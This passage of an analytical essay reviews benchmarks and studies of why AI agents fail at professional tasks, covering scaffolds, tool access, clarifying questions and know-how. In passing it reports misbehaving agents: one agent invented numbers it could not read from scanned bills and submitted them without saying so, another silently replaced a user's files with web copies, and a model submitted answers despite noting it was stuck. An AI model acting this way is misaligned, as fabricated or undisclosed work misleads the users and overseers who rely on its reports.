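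*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides much thinner evidence. The benchmark contains 240 freelance projects, most of which people had already completed for paying clients. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each agent's work. GPT-5 met this standard on 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and on 0.8% when it operated a computer through its screen. The difference, about four projects against two, is too small to show that one scaffold is better. The researchers had tuned the prompts for these runs, so the low scores do not simply reflect a lack of effort at elicitation.

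The best scaffold may also depend on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) reports results for four models on scientific tasks under both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither scaffold consistently produced higher scores. Swapping complete scaffolds also changes many things at once. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, keeps the model, tasks and time limit fixed, but the prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping still vary with the scaffold. Comparing complete scaffolds can help a firm choose one, but it reveals little about why an agent failed.

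### Which failures respond to general help?

Better prompts and scaffolds help most with formatting errors, at least when the agent can recognise them. Prompts can also make agents check their work far more often, but checking helps only if the agent can tell good work from bad. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures on the Remote Labor Index to agents that could not verify or correct their own work, especially on projects such as architecture and game development, where the result has to be looked at or played. They found corrupted files in 17.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete work in 35.7% and poor quality in 45.6%, with some deliverables in more than one category. Opening the files and comparing them with the brief should catch many of the corrupted or incomplete deliverables. But an agent needs a sense of what a client would accept to recognise poor quality, and telling it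 to check its work does not provide that.

The evidence on skipped instructions is weaker. In GDPval, failing to follow the request fully was the most common reason that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to professionals. The compulsory prompt makes the agent match its work to the request, but Patwardhan and colleagues tested it only on GPT-5, which had the fewest failures of this kind, and they do not report whether those failures became rarer. A checklist drawn from the request still seems likely to help, since the agent already has all the information it needs.

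Changing the tools did not solve the problem either. Mak and colleagues used a language model to sort failed attempts by their main cause. On APEX-Agents, the most common causes with every set of tools were omitted requirements, misapplied professional rules or definitions, and wrong numbers or formats. None of the conditions added an instruction to compare the work with the request, so one might still reduce omitted requirements. It is less likely to fix misapplied rules. Checking may help an agent that knows the right rule, but an agent that has the rule wrong will check its work against the same wrong rule. GDPval's prompt would make an agent working on the wholesaler's March accounts confirm that no column is cut off and that every file opens, but would not prompt it to ask which month earned the £6,000 rebate.

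A scaffold can include such questions, but it then contains professional know-how. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) tested this with people using AI rather than agents working alone. They asked 800 online participants, not recruited for negotiation expertise, to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation. Some used an ordinary chatbot, while others used AI tools built around a framework from a manual for professional negotiators. The framework has users identify, for example, where the parties already agree and what their own side cannot concede.

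Participants with the structured tools prepared more thoroughly than those with the chatbot, but they were no better at covering the risks of a proposed package of terms. Ma and colleagues observe that participants improved on the things the framework represented. They also found that participants seldom asked the AI to verify or challenge its analysis.

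## Does access to tools and records close the gap?

Suppose the agent that booked the £6,000 rebate in April never read the supplier agreement. It may have had no tool that opens the document store. It may have had the tool but used it badly, perhaps by searching for the supplier's trading name when the agreement gives only its legal name. Or it may have been able to open the agreement and never looked. Giving the agent access fixes the error only in the first case. In the other two, it needs more skill with the search tool or the habit of checking.

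### The same tasks with and without tools

Access helps most when the answer is in a document that the model has not seen. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a language model, includes biology questions that usually require a specific research paper. Models answered them with and without a search tool that held all the relevant papers. The tool raised scores greatly, and this was the report's only biology test on which models did not score below human experts. The models wrote their own search queries, so they could use the papers once they had access to them.

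*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, tests finding a record and reading it as separate skills. For questions about a figure in a paper, the model gets an image of the figure, the whole paper, or only the question. A model that succeeds with the image but fails with the paper can read the figure but has trouble locating it. If it fails only when it has to find the paper, it has trouble searching. The experts who wrote the questions had to make sure that only the intended source contained the answer. Laurent and colleagues also ran leading models with and without tools such as web search, and found that the benefit varied.

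Tools add less when the model could have done the task anyway. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found few image problems that an agent solved with tools but missed in both tool-free conditions. Many tool calls only confirmed an answer that the model could reach unaided, so a tool call in a successful run is poor evidence that the agent needed the tool. In *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026), tools consistently helped GPT-4o mini on general benchmarks. The stronger GPT-5 mini gained less, and it sometimes did worse with a weaker set of tools than with none. Neither study covers professional work, but they suggest that a tool's measured benefit to one model may not hold for its successor.

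*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) comes closer to professional work. Six models each handled 100 clinical cases in which they had to open the patient's chart one section at a time, choosing among ten sections such as diagnoses, medications and laboratory results. Compared with answering in a single step, five models gained between 2.5 and 20.3 percentage points, though even the best scored only 27%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5%. All six models made seven or eight calls per case, and GPT-5.4 opened the same sections as the others. It had read the record, but its answers did not change as they should have, so more access would not help.

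### When the agent gets exactly the right documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the difficulty lies in finding records. It simulated customer support at a bank, where the agent has to find the rules among 698 internal documents. Many of the tools it needs are mentioned only in those documents. An average task requires about 19 documents and 10 tool calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the bank's rules for that card require the agent to cancel it because of the card's recent transactions.

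Shi and colleagues found that when agents did their own searching, the best one, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks. When the researchers gave agents the documents each task required, the best one, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 39.7%. Perfect retrieval therefore removed about 19% of the failures, though this figure is rough because the two scores come from different models.

Missing documents cannot explain the other 60%, because two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each could be completed from the supplied documents, and worked through at least one solution by hand. Shi and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of reasoning over complicated, interdependent policies while the account data changes. The reviewers' check does not quite rule out missing know-how, because it shows only that the documents are enough for someone who already knows how, in Ryle's sense,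 to apply them.

Agents also searched badly. Some guessed early what the customer wanted and kept to that guess, when a question or a more specific search would have corrected them. With command-line search, GPT-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but ran roughly 2.3 times as many commands and took about nine times as long.

### How people and agents do the same work

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks to see where the agents departed from what a professional would have done, which a final score does not show. The tasks ranged from checking expenses to designing a logo. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task and gave every task to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 48 human recordings and 64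 agent recordings.

The human recordings captured screenshots, mouse movements and keystrokes. After cleaning, they averaged 981 actions each, compared with 34 for the agents. To make the two comparable, Wang and colleagues wrote software that split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model merged neighbouring pieces that belonged together and labelled each step with its goal, such as formatting a spreadsheet. The model then matched human steps to agent steps, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

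Agents mostly knew what steps a job involved. The paper's main figure is that human and agent workflows shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. Its appendix puts the overlap at about 75% for all human-agent pairs and 84% for pairs in which the agent reached the end of the task and the person worked without AI.

People carried out those steps with Excel, PowerPoint and design software, while agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos. When Wang and colleagues compared the finer steps, agents matched 34.9% of the steps taken by people who also programmed, but only 7.1% of those taken by people who didn't.

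Writing code is often a good choice. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88% less time than people. But their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and code worked badly when the information was in an image. In two tasks, agents had the records but could not read them properly. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It could not extract them, so it made up plausible numbers and handed in the spreadsheet without mentioning this. In the other task, the user supplied companies' annual reports as PDFs. The agent had trouble reading the numbers, abandoned the files and looked for the reports on the web, a switch the user might not notice. Those reports were public, so the search may only have wasted time, but with a client's private accounts it could have brought in the wrong data.

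Wang and colleagues then gave agents a human workflow to imitate. The agent working with the scanned bills now viewed each one in turn, extracted its data and combined the results correctly. Evidently, it could already read the bills. But the workflow supplied the procedure, so the result does not show whether the agent already knew to work that way. One successful run is also weak evidence, because agents vary from run to run.

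The same help, a description of the method, failed on a data-analysis task in which Manus could not navigate the folders to the files it needed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent already knew the procedure but could not carry it out. When a person collected the files first, Manus finished the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is the study's clearest example of a failure to reach the records that looked like incompetence at analysis.

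Access to tools and records would not have fixed every difference between the people and the agents. Two of the three people who designed a company web page made theirs work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent made a page for laptops only. Those two people were following an unwritten expectation of their trade, which no tool or file would have supplied. A general instruction to make the page practical for visitors would test whether the agents knew of this expectation.

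The study is small, and its agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well read scanned bills more reliably.

### Records that agents do not consult

*π-BENCH* (2026) tests whether agents use what a person told them earlier. It simulates a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier, each of whom gives an assistant 20 tasks in sequence. The opening requests leave out 524 requirements in total, such as a preferred file format. The agent can find them in earlier sessions or in files in the shared workspace, or by asking a specific question. If it does none of these, the simulated user eventually tells it the missing requirements.

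The benchmark scores proactivity and completeness separately:

proactivity = (requirements met unprompted + requirements asked about) / all hidden requirements.

Completeness is the share of checklist items that the work satisfies. Across nine models, average proactivity ranged from 43.1% for Kimi K2.5 to 67.0% for GPT-5.4, and completeness from 52.1% for Seed2.0 Pro to 67.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest proactivity but scored 61.6% on completeness, so it could do much of the work once the user had spelt everything out.

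One of the researcher's tasks shows how an unread record can look like missing tacit knowledge. The researcher asked for a week of meals costing 20 to 30 yuan each. Earlier sessions had established the researcher's body measurements, as well as a preference for tables, nutritional figures for every meal and a fallback option. DeepSeek V3.2's first answer kept to the budget but used none of this information. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a table with specific foods for each meal, but the researcher still had to ask for the nutritional figures and fallback meals.

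The researcher had already stated these preferences in earlier sessions, so the agent could have recovered them, and they were not tacit even in Collins's relational sense. The same mistakes from a new assistant would suggest that the assistant had not yet learnt how the researcher likes things done. A written guide to the preferences would repeat what is already on file. The agent may instead need an instruction to read the earlier sessions before starting. That instruction would add no information about meals, so if it were enough to prevent the mistakes, the fault lay in how the agent used its records.

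*π-BENCH* reports the opposite test, which removes the earlier sessions. For three models, proactivity on the last task in each linked group fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points. GPT-5.4's score fell from 78.5% to 64.9%. Agents were therefore using some of the history when they had it. Completeness fell by only 2.5 points, because the simulated user supplies whatever the agent misses. The paper lists ignored context as a common failure and gives examples like the meal plan, but does not count how often it happens.

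Some of the hidden requirements look more like know-how. When agents prepared legal matters for handover, they satisfied 84.1% of the checklist items but scored 38.1% for proactivity. They could draft the document but left the user to raise missing papers, obstacles and follow-up work. An experienced legal assistant would check for these in any handover, whatever the client had said before. A low proactivity score can therefore reflect unread records, missing know-how or know-how the agent did not use.

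### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a before-and-after case from a real shop, with no control group. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

Anthropic's first *Project Vend* post, from June 2025, describes about a month of trading in which the shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research and sold them at a loss. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and let them talk it into discounts. Anthropic thought many of these mistakes very likely happened because Claudius needed more scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and easier-to-use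 business tools.

By December 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Many things had changed in the meantime:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Instructions | Original prompt | Revised after the first phase |
| Procedure for new requests | Often quoted a price at once | Had to check prices and delivery times first |
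| Records | Its own notes | Customer database; purchase cost of stock always visible |
| Tools | Web search, email, messaging | Also a web browser, payment links, reminders and feedback forms |
| Other agents | None | A manager and a designer of branded goods |
| Locations | One shop in San Francisco | A second machine there, plus New York and London |
| Customers | Pressed hard for discounts | Had begun to tire of doing so |

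Several of these changes could have stopped Claudius from selling at a loss. It could now see what each item had cost, it had better tools for comparing suppliers, it had to check before quoting, and the manager set a minimum profit margin. A newer model might have avoided the mistake without this help, and even an unchanged agent might have lost less money once customers stopped pressing it for bargains. The timing does not separate these causes, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and there was no clear boundary between the phases.

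Anthropic considers the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes, and says the research tools also helped a lot. The claim about procedures is plausible, because Claudius could already search the web in the first phase but quoted prices without doing so. Similarly, GPT-5 in GDPval could inspect its slides but rarely did until a prompt required it. However, Anthropic gives no figures for the effect of the procedures alone.

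It does give figures for the manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite the manager. A before-and-after comparison of discounts alone would therefore be misleading, because it would make the manager look successful.

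Some failures also persisted despite better access. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius could have looked up the rules in its web browser, but neither agent identified a need to check. Asking the same model in isolation whether the contract was legal would show whether it had information about the law but failed to apply it.

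To separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up, Anthropic would have to compare all four combinations of the old and new models with the old and new tools and procedures. Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a similar business, could run this comparison with identical customers each time, but it would miss many of the tricks that real customers tried. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both the first-phase and second-phase set-ups, but its post gives no profit figures for either.

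## Do agents ask for what they have not been told?

The owner of the catering wholesaler settled the rebate terms by phone and they aren't in the files, so an agent can get them only by asking. To test whether it asks, a researcher can run the same job three ways: with the terms missing and nobody to ask, with the terms missing and the owner available, and with the terms in the prompt.

Suppose the agent correctly books the rebate in March when the prompt contains the terms. When the prompt omits them but the agent can ask the owner, it doesn't ask and books the rebate in April. The first run shows that it can do the bookkeeping, and in the second it could have got the terms by asking one question. Either it did not notice that anything was missing, or it noticed and carried on. Shortening GDPval's requests lowered GPT-5's scores, but that experiment did not test whether GPT-5 would have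 asked for the missing details.

### Deleting parts of a request

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built such a test by deleting information from complete task descriptions. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They used tasks from TheAgentCompany, from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and from MCP-Atlas, which tests whether agents can choose and use the right outside tools. A language model marked the pieces of information in each description and sorted them into four kinds:

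- A goal is what the agent has to produce. "Write the summary" leaves open what it should summarise and for whom.
- A constraint is a rule, threshold or method. "List top customers" does not define "top".
- An input is a file, system or other source. "Use the latest dataset" does not give its location.
- Context is background such as jargon or business rules. "Send the report to the team" assumes that the reader knows which team.

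The language model also scored how badly a wrong value would damage the task (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. It ranked the pieces by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

One task is to colour a spreadsheet's header row sky blue. With the colour deleted, the request is only to change the header's colour, and an agent could not use expertise with spreadsheets to work out which colour is wanted.

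A language model may wrongly label something as critical, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on each altered task, or variant, and classified it by the results. A variant is outcome-critical if every trial fails, divergent if some trials succeed but they end in different states, and benign if every trial reaches the same successful end. They dropped variants in which the deletion created a different but valid task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

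Agents worked on these tasks with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. A language model played the user, answering questions about the deleted text and replying to any others by telling the agent to use its best judgement. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5 on MCP-Atlas. A task counts as passed if at least one of three tries succeeded.

| Information deleted | Complete request | Without the ask tool | With the ask tool | Points regained |
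|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 13.2 |
| Two pieces | 100% | 38.7% | 80.6% | 41.9 |

With two pieces missing, the ask tool removed 68% of the failures. The model still failed about a fifth of the tasks. It had passed all of them with complete requests because the researchers kept only tasks that it and two other models had passed. The two rows cover different tasks, so they do not show that losing more information makes it easier to recover.

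Most of the recovery came from the outcome-critical variants, where Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate rose from 14% to 70%. On the divergent variants, it rose from 73% to 77%.

How often a model asked depended heavily on the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the ask tool in 73% of trials on MCP-Atlas but in only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro. On the outcome-critical software variants, its pass rate rose only from 45% to 48%. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials on SWE-Bench Pro, and its pass rate on the same variants rose from 0% to 71%, about the same as with complete requests. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on SWE-Bench Pro.

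Deleting context lowered pass rates the least. Without the ask tool, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 92% of MCP-Atlas variants with missing context, 37% of those with a missing constraint and 41% of those with a missing input. The tool raised the last two figures by more than 40 points each but did not improve the first. Context is the category closest to know-how, and the model apparently knew or could infer much of this general background, but it could not guess facts specific to the task. However, only about a dozen variants lacked context, and the deleted context was all background that somebody had thought to write down.

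Whether information is removed or made vague may also matter. In a check on candidate variants from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash passed 30% when the information was removed and 19% when it was replaced with a vague phrase such as "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages agents to make a confident assumption, whereas missing information is easier for them to notice.

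They also report gain per question, the points gained divided by the total number of questions a model asked. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points with 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question. The measure favours models that seldom ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio on TheAgentCompany, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of trials and gained less than five points.

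### Gaps that appear only during the work

LHAW removes information from the opening request. In real tasks, agents often can't notice a gap until later. For example, an agent has no reason to ask about the rebate until it opens a credit note dated 9 April.

Trinh and colleagues, also at Scale AI, designed HiL-Bench around such gaps. It has 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries written in the language SQL. Human annotators inserted 1,131 "blockers", between three and five per task. A blocker is a problem in the instructions that the agent cannot resolve alone:

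- In 42% of blockers, a value is missing. One query involves counting "quick" pit stops in motor races, but nothing defines quick.
- In 36%, the wording allows several readings. Different users may include different countries in "the Middle East".
- In 22%, instructions conflict. One request is for statistics about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The researchers rejected blockers that an experienced developer could guess, such as a default of three retries after an error, so every remaining blocker is a missing fact about the case. Know-how may help an agent see that it needs to ask, but it cannot supply the answer.

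Agents attempted the tasks under three conditions: with the blockers and nobody to ask, with the blockers and an ask tool, and with full information. A language model behind the ask tool compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one, the agent gets the missing detail. Otherwise, it gets the reply "irrelevant question". The tool rejects broad questions and resolves at most one blocker at a time. When the researchers checked it against human labels, it missed 9% of the relevant questions. Agents might do somewhat better with a helpful colleague, who would be more forgiving.

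An agent could resolve every blocker by asking about everything, which would make it useless to a busy client. Ask-F1 scores both sides of the problem:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an agent resolves four of a task's five blockers by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The simple average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

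| Work and model | Pass rate, full information | Pass rate, ask tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
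| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The pass rates again count the best of three tries. They make the models seem to notice gaps less often than they do, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. SQL tasks have four blockers on average, and an agent that resolved each one independently with a probability of 0.61 would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Recall measures noticing more directly, and by that measure Claude Opus 4.6 found most of the SQL gaps.

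The scores with full information are high partly because the researchers used necessity and sufficiency checks to choose the tasks. The benchmark shows that an agent can fail a task it could otherwise do because it didn't ask for information, but it cannot show what share of failures in professional work happen this way.

To confirm that the gaps emerge during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests and the ask tool but no way to inspect the database or the business rules. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, since both halves of a contradiction often appear in the request itself. A firm whose agent asked all its questions at the start of a job would therefore miss most of these gaps.

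### How the models fail

The reasons for failing to ask can differ between models. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong, and found a different pattern of failures in each developer's models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 seldom noticed when they were missing information. They asked fewer than two questions per task on average and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions, and giving them someone to ask hardly changed how they failed. In one run, a database column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live system, according to the business notes, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions".

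Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In SQL runs where it pursued the wrong objective or invented something, it did this in nine of 20 without the ask tool and eight of 20 with it. Only the second figure reflects its willingness to ask for help, because without the tool it had nobody to ask. It also tended to explore at length without taking the decisive step, using up to five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as other models.

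Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on SQL, 6.6 per task, but barely a third were relevant. When it could ask, the share of its tool-use failures in which it never made the crucial call fell from 56% to 18%, though most of the remaining failures then involved calls with wrong details. On software tasks it asked only 2.7 questions per task, and this benefit disappeared.

These patterns call for different remedies. An instruction to ask when unsure is unlikely to help when a model is confident in a false belief. Claude's eight runs look more like elicitation failure, because the model had already identified the problem and had a way to resolve it.

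The patterns recur across SQL and software, and Trinh and colleagues regard them as stable properties of each model family, but not all of them persisted in the next release. GPT-5.4 passed 9% of all tasks with the ask tool, while GPT-5.5 passed 29%, the highest score in the full results. On software alone, the pass rate rose from 1% to 32% and recall from 27% to 55%. Anthropic's models changed less, from 24% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 27% for Claude Opus 4.7.

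In a later post, Trinh, Luu and colleagues still put the ceiling at around 30%, compared with 80% to 90% for agents with full information. They note that their first results all came from one scaffold, SWE-Agent, and that complete products such as Claude Code and Codex have since become common. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, so the same model might ask more often there.

### Does it matter when the answer arrives?

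An agent may ask the right question only after doing most of the work incorrectly. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of delay separately from the ability to notice a gap. They took 84 of the LHAW variants, switched off the ask tool and inserted the missing fact partway through the job. They timed the insertion as a percentage of the steps the model needed when it had the complete request. They ran more than 6,000 trials across four models, testing three of them on all three benchmarks.

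| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

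On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early helped almost as much as having it from the start, but learning it halfway through gave almost no benefit. This makes sense because everything an agent does depends on what it is trying to produce. A missing input, by contrast, affects only the steps that use it, and the agent may find it by looking around.

The figures from Gulati and colleagues do not support their general conclusion that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learnt the goal, constraint or input 90% of the way through did better than agents that never learnt it. On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal late made practically no difference, but learning the input late lowered the score. Each figure for a delayed answer comes from 18 to 31 model-task pairs, so gaps of a few points mean little.

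The timing effect complicates the comparison between asking and full information. A full-information condition supplies all the facts before the agent starts, when they help most. In HiL-Bench, an agent has to work for a while before it can see what to ask, so it gets its answers later even if it notices each gap immediately. Some of the shortfall may come from that delay. A fairer comparison would supply each fact when a competent worker would have found they needed it.

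In a separate set of 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues restored the ask tool and recorded when models used it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider this timing far too late for questions about goals. On this benchmark, however, even early answers about the goal had not helped. Agents passed 8% to 12% of tasks when they received the goal partway through and 12% when they never received it, because they failed most tasks whatever they knew.

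Pu and colleagues had found much higher rates of asking on variants from the same benchmark: 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two studies used different selections of tasks, and their set-ups may have differed in other ways. A figure such as "asks in half of its sessions" therefore describes a model's behaviour in one set-up rather than a fixed trait.

### Telling agents to ask

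If agents can spot the gaps but are reluctant to interrupt, a sentence encouraging them to ask should help a lot. Pu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas by adding a note about the user to the agent's prompt. They measured partial progress, the share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed, which was 39.3% without the ask tool.

| Note in the prompt | Questions asked | Points gained from the ask tool |
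|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| The user is doing other work but is available | 241 | 23.8 |
| The user is sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The notes strongly affected how much the model asked. Telling it that the user was busy lowered its score by several points, so a firm can easily suppress useful questions by accident. Encouraging it to ask had a much smaller effect on the score. When told that the user was waiting, the model asked 80 more questions than with no note but scored only 2.3 points higher. It still scored about 18 points lower than on the complete requests, so reluctance to interrupt can't explain most of that shortfall.

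Changing the scaffold did not help much either. Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on TheAgentCompany's variants under four scaffolds, including one that made it plan first and one that made it assess its own work. The planning agent asked in 80% of trials, compared with 73% under the simplest scaffold. With the ask tool, the agent passed between 37% and 40% of the variants under each of the four scaffolds.

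In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in agents that operate desktop programs through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Their 538 tasks involve software for work such as video editing and 3D modelling. In 152 of them, a simulated user answers questions, interrupts or gives feedback, and 32 of these are mainly about obtaining missing information. When a task called for a question, the prompt for the Kimi K2.6 agent included an explicit instruction to ask the user a precise question if the request was ambiguous or lacked details.

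Agents still rarely asked. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 both had their lowest success rates on the clarification tasks, which Wang and colleagues say is mainly because agents commit to a first guess. Both agents did best when the user told them specifically what to correct, which suggests they can use information once somebody volunteers it.

DeskCraft is weaker evidence than HiL-Bench because it has no full-information condition. GPT-5.4 completed only 31.6% of the ordinary tasks, where the request was complete from the start, and 27.6% of the interactive ones. An agent that fails a clarification task may have guessed wrongly or been unable to work the software.

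### Training a model to ask

Based on the failed runs, Trinh and colleagues suspected that models could learn when to ask but had not been trained enough to do so. To test this, they used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, a model much smaller than the leading ones. They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and held back 30 more tasks of each kind for testing.

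The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker, and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated a resolved one. At the end it earned the share of the task's blockers that it had discovered. On a task with five blockers, an agent that found four with six questions would earn

4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 4/5 = 1.8.

An agent that found the same four with 50 questions would score −2.6, worse than the zero it would get for never asking.

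After training, both versions asked more relevant questions, resolved more blockers and completed more of the held-out tasks. The reward gave no credit for a correct query or repair, so training did not directly optimise the final score. The model's results probably improved because of the information it obtained.

The skill also transferred between domains. The version trained only on SQL asked better questions on software tasks, and the version trained only on software asked better questions on SQL tasks, though each improved less than on the tasks it was trained on. Trinh and colleagues take this as their strongest evidence that the model learnt a general ability to detect uncertainty that it could not resolve alone. SQL tasks contain very little about how to repair software, so what transferred is very unlikely to be knowledge of software repair.

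Every task in training and testing had between three and five blockers, and every version used the same ask tool. The model may therefore have learnt that tasks of this sort always contain several gaps, and what style of question the tool accepts, rather than when to ask. Its improved precision suggests that it is not simply asking more questions, but it could still be asking out of habit, with better-aimed questions. Running the trained model on complete requests, or on LHAW's benign variants, would help to settle this, because a model that had learnt when to ask would seldom ask there.

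### Judgement or professional know-how?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that judgement, not capability, holds agents back on these tasks. Their results support a narrower claim, that the models can usually do the work once somebody has found and filled every gap. Finding the gaps is also part of the work, and often the part that takes experience.

A bookkeeper asks which month's purchases a credit note covers because she knows that rebates tend to arrive after the month that earned them. An intelligent newcomer sees an amount and a date, and nothing looks missing. If the newcomer succeeds when given full information, they may still have lacked know-how, because full information also shows which facts matter. The agents in *π-BENCH* that drafted legal handovers competently but left the user to point out missing papers may have been in the same position as the newcomer.

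Differences between kinds of work fit this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in SQL tasks but 35% in software tasks, where its questions were also half as precise. If noticing gaps were one general skill, its results should have been more even, unless gaps in software are harder to see. Trinh and colleagues suggest that they are, because models know a great deal about common programming practice and fill a gap with the usual pattern without noticing the gap. If so, knowing the usual practice can hurt an agent that has not also learnt when a client is likely to want something else.

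The transfer between SQL and software suggests a general skill instead, as do the runs in which Claude wrote that it was stuck and then submitted. Both factors probably contribute, but HiL-Bench cannot show how much each does because it has no results for people. If experienced analysts resolved nearly all the blockers and bright newcomers resolved about as many as Claude, the difference between the two groups would measure what experience adds.

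A simpler test would use only the agents. A researcher could stop an agent after it has inspected the database and separately ask the same model to list everything in the request that it cannot determine. If the list includes the missing definition of a "quick" pit stop, the model was able to notice the gap but didn't while working, which is elicitation failure. If the list omits it, the researcher could add a general reminder to look for undefined terms, missing thresholds and conflicting rules. If the agent still misses the gap, but asks the right question after reading a page on how analysts handle racing data, it probably lacked the know-how.

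## Does written expert know-how close the gap?

A page of advice on late credit notes might be enough for the wholesaler's agent to put the £6,000 rebate in March. Developers usually supply such advice as a skill file, which may also hold templates, reference tables and small programs for the agent to run. At first, the agent sees only the file's name and a short description, and it decides whether to open the rest.

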